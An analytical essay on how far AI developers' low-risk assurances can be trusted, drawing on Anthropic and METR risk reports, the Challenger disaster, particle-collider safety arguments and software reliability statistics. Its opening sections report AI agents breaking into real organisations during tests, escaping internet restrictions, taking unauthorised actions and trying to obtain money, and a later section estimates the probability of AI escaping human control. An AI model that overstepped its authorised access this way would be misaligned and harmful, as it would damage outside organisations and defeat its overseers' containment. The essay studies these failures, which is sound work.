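A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The rating for Opus 5.5 was higher than the rating for Opus 5 two months earlier because of what Anthropic had learned about its existing models, not because of Opus 5.5 itself. In the card of 1 September, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and referred readers to its August report.

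In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic based the model's risk rating on three claims: Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, Fable 5 posed very low risk, and Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, a different configuration of the same underlying model as Fable 5, was one of the models that had broken into real organisations during tests. If Anthropic had underestimated the risk from that underlying model, the error also affected its rating for Opus 5.

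The change is hard to interpret because the ratings are words without probabilities. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic itself mixed up the two ratings in the summary of its June card, which originally gave the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed section. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had also said the risk was very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, so the estimate had already risen once without a change of label.

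The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also says that the risk rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence than before because the models had outgrown the best tests. However, the February report's summary had rated that risk "very low", although one passage called it "low for the time being". The post also describes an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and had to reassess the risk afterwards. In February it had listed these filters among its main protections, so that assurance apparently relied on an incomplete safeguard.

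Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these changes, and doing so makes its favourable ratings easier to believe. The earlier ratings may have been reasonable when they were made, since new evidence can change a careful estimate. But outsiders should probably assume that a current rating of "low" could be revised upwards within weeks.

### Tests that reached real systems

The disclosures behind the new rating concerned tests of how well AI agents can attack computer systems. Developers run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, often with its usual safeguards switched off, and they have to keep the model from attacking anyone outside the test.

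In July 2026, OpenAI ran such a test, wrongly assuming that its agents were isolated from each other and from the outside world. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

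These measures did not solve the problem. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work that let its most capable models use tools.

Anthropic had made a similar assumption. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations during incorrectly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. It halted cybersecurity tests by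 outside groups, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and planned an independent review with METR.

Another incident supports Anthropic's view that the models were partly at fault. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so they were relying on the model itself, rather than on isolation, to keep its actions within what they had authorised.

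Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Three incidents in that many runs would be about one in 47,000, but this rate means little unless we know how many runs had the same faulty configuration or gave the model a reason to attack. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully said which models, period and kinds of test the review covered, or whether it could confirm there had been no other incidents. The office also asked how one of the models had tried to obtain money and how close it came to succeeding. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

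These events show that the developers were wrong to assume their tests were contained. They don't refute the claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely, because breaking into a few organisations does far less harm than the catastrophes described in the risk reports. But they weaken some of the reasons for that claim. Anthropic's argument that sabotage is unlikely depends partly on models having no harmful goals and on staff noticing any attempt to cause harm. Some of the models took harmful actions, and more than three months passed between the earliest incident and its disclosure.

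### The space shuttle

Later space shuttle flights could test an assurance about a serious accident much more directly. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones.

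The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two flights ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been just under one in a million. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance was about 39%. The record therefore overwhelmingly supports the engineers' estimate over the managers'.

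The space shuttle flew 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster without losing a crew. That record was only weak evidence for the managers' estimate that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if they were right, but it also had a 79% chance if the risk was 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. The likelihood ratio in the managers' favour was therefore only about 1.3. A few uneventful months with an AI model may likewise do little to distinguish a low risk from a very low one.

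The shuttle is also a reason to look at disagreement inside an organisation. NASA's managers quoted a reassuring figure while their engineers had a much more worrying one, and an outsider who heard only the official figure would not have known about the dispute. In Anthropic's survey, five of 16 people at first gave a more worrying answer than the one in the risk report. They may have misunderstood the question, and Anthropic published their original answers in the model's system card. But the range of opinion among people who know a system well is useful evidence, and readers lose it when the summary is only "none".

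The comparison has limits. Each shuttle flight tested roughly the same machine, whereas developers replace their models every few months and there are no repeated AI catastrophes to count. The shuttle is also famous because it failed. Many managers have given low estimates of risk for machines that then worked as promised, but few people write about those cases.

Public discussion of AI has the same bias. Suppose developers give 100 assurances and five turn out to be wrong. If the public learns of 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, it will learn of 14 cases, almost a third of them failures. Some failures also stay hidden, as the gap in Anthropic's filters did for eleven months, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. With so few documented cases, most of them from one company, nobody can work out a reliable failure rate for developers' assurances.

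### Who reviews the developers?

METR depends on developers for access, which gives it a reason to be gentle with them. Mother Jones reports that companies still decide whether to grant this access, and that METR's arrangement with Anthropic falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners, to whom Anthropic has compared such reviewers. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

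METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It told Mother Jones that it considers minimising such pressures extremely important, and that it therefore refuses the companies' money and tries to be open about the terms of its work. After Anthropic offered a job to a member of the November team, METR changed its policy to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw from the project.

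Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR said this was part of a pilot process and wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information in future. Anthropic let METR publish the critical May review without redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic did not use the veto to hide bad news, but weaker evidence of what a company would do with a review that concluded its main product was unsafe.

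Limited access also restricts what reviewers can verify. For its October 2025 review, METR wanted to check Anthropic's official answers to its questions by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but METR could not directly verify some of the figures, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next.

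thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR later reviewed the report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was low. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so its information was already a month old when Anthropic published it.

Some arrangements give reviewers more freedom. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had no right to approve its conclusions. METR cautioned, however, that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. The companies also took part voluntarily, so one with something to hide could have declined.

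By late September 2026, METR had listed 22 risk assessments on its website, 19 of which it did in partnership with developers. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without asking the developer.

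## What is a one-in-a-million claim worth if the argument may be wrong?

Suppose a developer went further than Anthropic's "very low" and put the chance that its model would cause a catastrophe at one in a million. That number would depend on an argument that could be wrong, and METR found mistakes even in arguments whose conclusions it accepted. Physicists have faced the same problem with experiments that some people feared could destroy the Earth.

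### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors can only say how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so the probability of X is the sum of the two:

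P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. If P(X|A) means the probability of X given A, this gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A), which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would still leave only a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then:

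P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind a stated probability is mistaken, accounts for 99.9% of it. If a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

Doubt about an argument could lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the stated figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's figure at face value, the probability would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

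### How often are careful arguments wrong?

Retractions give a rough idea of how often scientific papers have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a study of MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, which found that journals had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract a paper only when someone notices a serious problem, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, though it may differ in physics.

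Hospital staff are another useful comparison, because they have strong reasons to get simple arithmetic right. Across several studies, they gave the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude. They think one in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb predicted an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he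 estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since no one yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

Physicists usually publish a measurement with an error bar, their own estimate of how wrong it might be. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements of the fundamental constants and found that the error bars were consistently too narrow. In one case they describe, Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by three times its stated uncertainty because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

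Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, ran a much larger check on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. The table shows how often the result exceeded 2 and 5, alongside the rates expected under a normal distribution (the bell curve).

| Measurements | Above 2 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|
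| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Differences above 2 were three to eight times as common as the bell curve predicts, but differences above 5 were at least 35,000 times as common. Error bars are therefore a tolerable guide to ordinary mistakes but a very poor guide to extreme ones. The cause can be something nobody considered. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, it took five years for anyone to think that current leaking from a local railway might be disturbing measurements of a particle's mass, as it was.

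### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could start an unstoppable reaction in the air or the oceans. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes the analysis by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a reaction between nitrogen nuclei to spread, and that one consuming the whole atmosphere was less likely still. But they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and they recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

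In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. By her account, he had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the theoretical work. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, because he apparently never corrected her article.

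Three in a million would not have been an absurd allowance for the chance that the argument was wrong. The formula gives this figure if the analysis had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw left a three in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. There is no evidence that Compton reasoned this way, and Bethe thought the physics ruled out doubts that large. But the designers of Castle Bravo, at the same laboratory, also knew that a mistake could be very serious, and they still made one.

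### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 some people feared that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), could destroy the planet. The main worry was that RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together, might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the usual kinds. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) is a legal study of these disputes.

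According to the paper, the physicist Frank Wilczek apparently started the controversy while trying to calm fears about black holes. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the media took up the idea.

Brookhaven consulted a panel of four physicists, including Wilczek. The panel saw no reason to delay the collider, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a 2016 study. In the revised version of the panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain that a disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough, collisions to produce such lumps, and those lumps to be negatively charged. They judged each condition unlikely and described a catastrophe as "firmly excluded" by established physics.

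They also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Three other physicists, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, reasoned that strangelets made in space would end up in stars and blow them up. They used the rarity of exploding stars to calculate that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was below two in 100 million.

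Kent objected to what the physicists concluded from these limits. Dar and his co-authors said their result meant RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit allows, running it for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven report said limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

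Kent later guessed at the cause of this mistake. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, if a collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, there would have been about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon by now. If the risk were one in 10,000, there would have been only one on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a large risk but almost none against a risk of one in 10,000.

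Kent also multiplied the upper limits on the risk by the world's population of six billion. A limit of two in 100 million becomes 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rujula called this multiplication "absurd". Kent stressed that the real risk could well be zero, but he thought an upper limit was reassuring only if people would accept a risk that high.

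After Kent's criticism, the panel removed the comforting descriptions and relied on the theoretical arguments, which Kent had not challenged. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised report. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

Even if the limits had been interpreted correctly, the argument behind them could still have been wrong. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the calculation by Dar and his co-authors. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk Dar and his co-authors calculated. Kent's own paper shows how easily errors survive. In 2015 he corrected one of the panel's limits, which he had misstated by a factor of two in the published version, though the error didn't affect his argument.

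### Is survival evidence of safety?

Arguments from nature have another weakness when they rely on our survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people can only find themselves on a planet that still exists, so they would see an unbroken record of survival even if cosmic disasters were frequent.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) contains a simple model of this bias. Suppose an enormous volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. In 1,000 such histories, 500 have no eruption and 50 have an eruption that humanity survives. People alive afterwards find traces of an eruption in only 50 of these 550 histories, or 9%, so they underestimate the probability of an eruption more than fivefold. If humanity could never survive an eruption, only the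 500 histories without one would have people in them, and those people would find no traces.

The bias is worst for vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a violent collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues noted that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had happened without causing vacuum decay, and concluded that the chance of RHIC causing it was at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But nobody could have seen it happen elsewhere, because the destruction would arrive with the light from it, so the evidence is much weaker than so low a bound would imply.

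Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument. For most disasters, they looked at objects whose destruction people could have survived, such as other planets and very old stars. For vacuum decay, they used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before decay reached that part of space. They concluded that natural disasters of these kinds happen at most about once in a billion years. Assuming that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

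Kent found a flaw in the repair. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he objected that most disasters can destroy a planet only after it forms, so its formation date is no evidence of how common they are. Tegmark and Bostrom thank him in their revised paper, which uses that date only for vacuum decay. Kent also argued that cautious assumptions justify a factor of ten instead of 1,000, which would weaken the limit to one in ten billion a year. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the original gap, but neither that gap nor the flaw Kent found showed that the collider was dangerous.

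### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the debate, this time mainly about microscopic black holes. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation. But nobody has observed this radiation directly, and some physicists had suggested using colliders to test for it. Critics therefore asked whether it was safe to assume that the black holes would evaporate.

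Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already been equivalent to 100,000 LHC programmes, "and the planet still exists". Survival bias weakens this argument, and so does a difference in speed. Anything that cosmic rays produce usually moves fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while a collider's products could be slow enough to stay.

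The review therefore included backup arguments, mostly from a paper by Giddings and Mangano. If black holes did not evaporate, they should still carry an electric charge. The Earth would then already have stopped many black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible harm. If black holes were somehow both stable and neutral, they would either take billions of years to harm the Earth or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The evidence from dense stars largely avoids survival bias, because people could have survived the loss of a distant star.

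Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think the review should settle the question, because nobody had estimated how likely a flaw was or how dangerous one would be. The reviewers were not very independent either. CERN's management commissioned the review, and four of its five authors, including Mangano, worked at CERN.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be a fair estimate if the physics is right, but it is not credible as an overall probability. Even if only one in a million arguments this careful were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁴ for the overall figure to hold, and nobody could justify that number. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but this would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in a million.

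### When is a tiny probability justified?

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the confidence an argument produces from the confidence a person should have after allowing for mistakes in it. In Alexander's example, an election model gives the incumbent less than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. If one in 1,000 such models has a serious flaw, and the incumbent has an even chance of losing whenever the model is flawed, the actual chance of losing is about one in 2,000, more than 500,000 times what the model implies.

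In a lottery, by contrast, it is reasonable to believe that the chance of matching six numbers drawn from 49 is about one in 14 million. Even if there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged the draw, a ticket holder has no reason to think that the cheat favours their ticket, so their chance of winning stays about the same. Operators can also check the odds against many past draws.

The difference comes from P(X|not A), the chance of the event if the argument is flawed. The table shows its effect when an argument gives the event a one-in-a-billion chance and has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed.

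| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| One in 100 | One in 100,000 |
| One in 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a million | One in 500 million |
| One in a billion | One in a billion |

Finding a flaw in a safety argument removes one reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely, but others may remain. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about RHIC, arguing that the assumptions that undermine the evidence from the Moon and the stars do not make dangerous strangelets any easier to produce. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use for P(X|not A) at the LHC. This uncertainty is a good reason to object to a claim of extremely low risk, but it does not show that the risk was high.

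The formula also does not forbid everyday actions. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues note that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

A second argument can also reduce the risk from argument failure. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. But arguments often share assumptions. If the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both fail one time in 10,000, so adding the second reduces the risk only tenfold. Kent raised this problem about RHIC, where the limits from nature depended on some of the same physics as the theoretical case. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended assigning people to look for flaws, which is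 one way to find shared mistakes.

### A developer's claim that its model is harmless

A developer that says its model cannot cause a catastrophe is claiming that P(X|A) is zero. The formula then becomes:

P(X) = P(X|not A) P(not A)

All the remaining risk comes from argument failure. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can fail in each of the ways that Ord and colleagues describe. Anthropic's February argument treated full automation of research as the point where danger begins, and METR questioned this theory. OpenAI modelled its cybersecurity test as isolated from the outside world, but it was not. Anthropic miscounted the answers to its staff survey, a simple calculation error.

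These examples suggest that more than one in 1,000 AI safety cases are flawed. But METR still accepted Anthropic's ratings, so the chance of a flaw may be high while the chance that a flaw leads to catastrophe is low. The next table shows the overall probability of catastrophe for several combinations of these two chances.

| Chance that the safety case is flawed | Catastrophe one in 10,000 if flawed | Catastrophe one in 100 if flawed |
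|---|---|---|
| 1% | One in a million | One in 10,000 |
| 10% | One in 100,000 | One in 1,000 |
| 50% | One in 20,000 | One in 200 |

If a developer's safety case has a 10% chance of being flawed, then to justify an overall risk of one in a million, the developer needs a separate reason to think that the chance of catastrophe would be at most one in 100,000 even if the safety case were wrong. One such reason is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but this stops being true as models become more capable. Tests without failures can also help, but how much depends on how many there are and how closely they resemble real use.

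The speed of takeoff also affects P(X|not A), because a slow takeoff leaves time to correct a flaw. Suppose a flawed safety case leads to catastrophe 5% of the time in a rapid takeoff and 0.1% of the time otherwise. If the probability of rapid takeoff is 20%, P(X|not A) is about 1.1%, and rapid takeoff accounts for more than 90% of that. A developer that calls its system safe is therefore also making an assumption, at least implicitly, about how likely rapid takeoff is.

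AI developers have weaker grounds for their safety assurances than the physicists who assessed particle colliders. Cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years, but advanced AI has no such natural precedent. The physicists could also rely on well-tested theories, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a highly capable AI will behave.

The chance that an argument is wrong matters much less to someone who already thinks the risk is substantial. If an argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, a small chance that it is flawed barely changes the total, and correcting the flaw could raise or lower the estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The formula is therefore a reason to distrust assurances that the risk is extremely small, but it doesn't support any particular high estimate.

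### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark has proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", named after Compton's reported limit. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The paper suggests how to estimate it for one plan, in which people use AI systems to oversee more capable ones, which then oversee still more capable ones. The estimate would come from how often the overseers succeed in realistic tests.

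The name is a little misleading, since Compton's number probably did not come from a calculation. The paper puts the number at three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Kent's account, and calls the story apocryphal.

A published estimate would still be more useful than a phrase such as "very low", because other people could check the assumptions and see how the number changed. The paper also notes that the constant covers only one use of the oversight plan, and that the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of occasions for losing it. If each occasion carried an independent 1% risk, for example, people would have about a 61% chance of keeping control through 50 of them.

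The estimate would also need to account for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose the tests implied a one in 100,000 chance of losing control, but there was a 10% chance that they did not represent how a much more capable AI would behave, and in that case the chance of losing control was 5%. The overall probability would be about 0.5%, or one in 200. Making the tests more precise would barely change that figure, but evidence that they remain valid for more capable systems could reduce it substantially.

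## How much testing would support a very low risk estimate?

A developer could offer many tests without a failure as evidence that its model poses very low risk. Under ideal conditions, a short formula gives the number of tests needed to support a given risk estimate, which is very large for the smallest risks.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, the results are independent of one another, and the tests are a fair sample of real use. The chance of no failures in n tests is:

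(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This equals 5% when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 3 in 10,000, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million tests in total to reach one in a million.

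Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found three break-ins. If the runs were independent and representative, that result puts the upper bound on the break-in rate at about one in 18,000. Even with no break-ins, the bound would still have been one in 47,000.

These bounds apply to a single test, but a risk report covers everything a model does after release. If a model will carry out a billion tasks, keeping the chance of even one catastrophic failure below one in a million requires a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per task. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 × 10¹⁵ clean tests. Developers can reduce the number of tests needed by testing for something more common than a catastrophe, such as any unauthorised action. If only one unauthorised action in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, the bound on catastrophes is 1,000 times lower than the bound on unauthorised actions. But the tests do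 not establish that ratio, so developers need separate evidence for it.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers have faced this question with aircraft software. Civil aircraft systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software was this reliable. They calculated that, for an observer with no earlier information, the chance of running t more hours without a failure after t₀ hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion.

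Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

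Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem either. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures appear early, leaving those that rarely do. Data on some large systems suggest that about a third of their faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one.

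Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that this shifts the doubt to matters such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on how low a failure rate anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

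AI developers can likewise run huge numbers of short tests, so a bound of one in a million per task may be feasible for a model that answers brief questions. The same bound is much harder to reach for agents that work for long periods. Three million day-long tests would take 10,000 copies of a model 300 days, which is longer than developers usually wait before releasing a new model.

### Adding a clean record to a prior belief

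A developer may have reasons to think a failure is unlikely before running any tests, and it can use Bayes' rule to combine those reasons with the test results. But Bayes' rule requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify so many numbers.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend. The assessor might be 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and have no firm view beyond that. Many sets of probabilities fit this statement. The method updates all of them on the test results and gives the most pessimistic answer. If the assessor can defend more beliefs, fewer sets fit, and the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

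Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* to check a kind of reasoning they had met in safety assessments. An expert who was 99% confident that a system failed less than once in 100,000 uses might claim a failure rate of only one in 1,000, and treat that figure as certain because it seemed so cautious. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that the system always fails, so the overall chance of failure on any one use is just over 1%, ten times what the expert claimed.

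Clean tests help a great deal here, because a system that always fails could not pass them. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its model cannot fail in a certain way at all, and then runs 10,000 clean tests. The worst case is now a model that fails about once in 10,000 tasks, which is rare enough to have a 37% chance of passing every test but common enough to matter. The chance that the next task fails is at most:

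(0.1 × 0.37 × 0.0001) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.000004

This is about one in 250,000. The table gives the same worst case for other levels of confidence.

| Prior confidence that the model cannot fail | No tests | 10,000 clean tests | 1 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 25 million |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 270 million |

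Even a modest prior belief that the model cannot fail lowers the risk estimate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next task fails is about one in 10,000 by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts with no information. Starting with 50% confidence that the model cannot fail reduces this to one in 36,000.

However, the table covers only the next task. If the model will carry out a billion tasks, the worst-case chance of at least one failure after 10,000 clean tests is almost 50%, 10% or 1%, the same as with no tests. The tests would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100 million tasks, but it would almost certainly occur during a billion tasks. For a long deployment, a clean record of this size adds very little to the developer's original confidence, so the developer needs other good evidence for that confidence.

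### Why AI strains the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even ordinary programs are much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody could predict the difference from tests. A general-purpose AI model has a far wider range of uses, some of which its developer has not thought of. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails one in 1,000 of those. These failures alone give an overall failure rate of one in 100,000, and no number of tests on other kinds of task would reveal them.

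The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that it can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". In their model, one failure can make the next more likely. If a failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, 10,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as about 1,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If every failure is followed by another, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as a single test.

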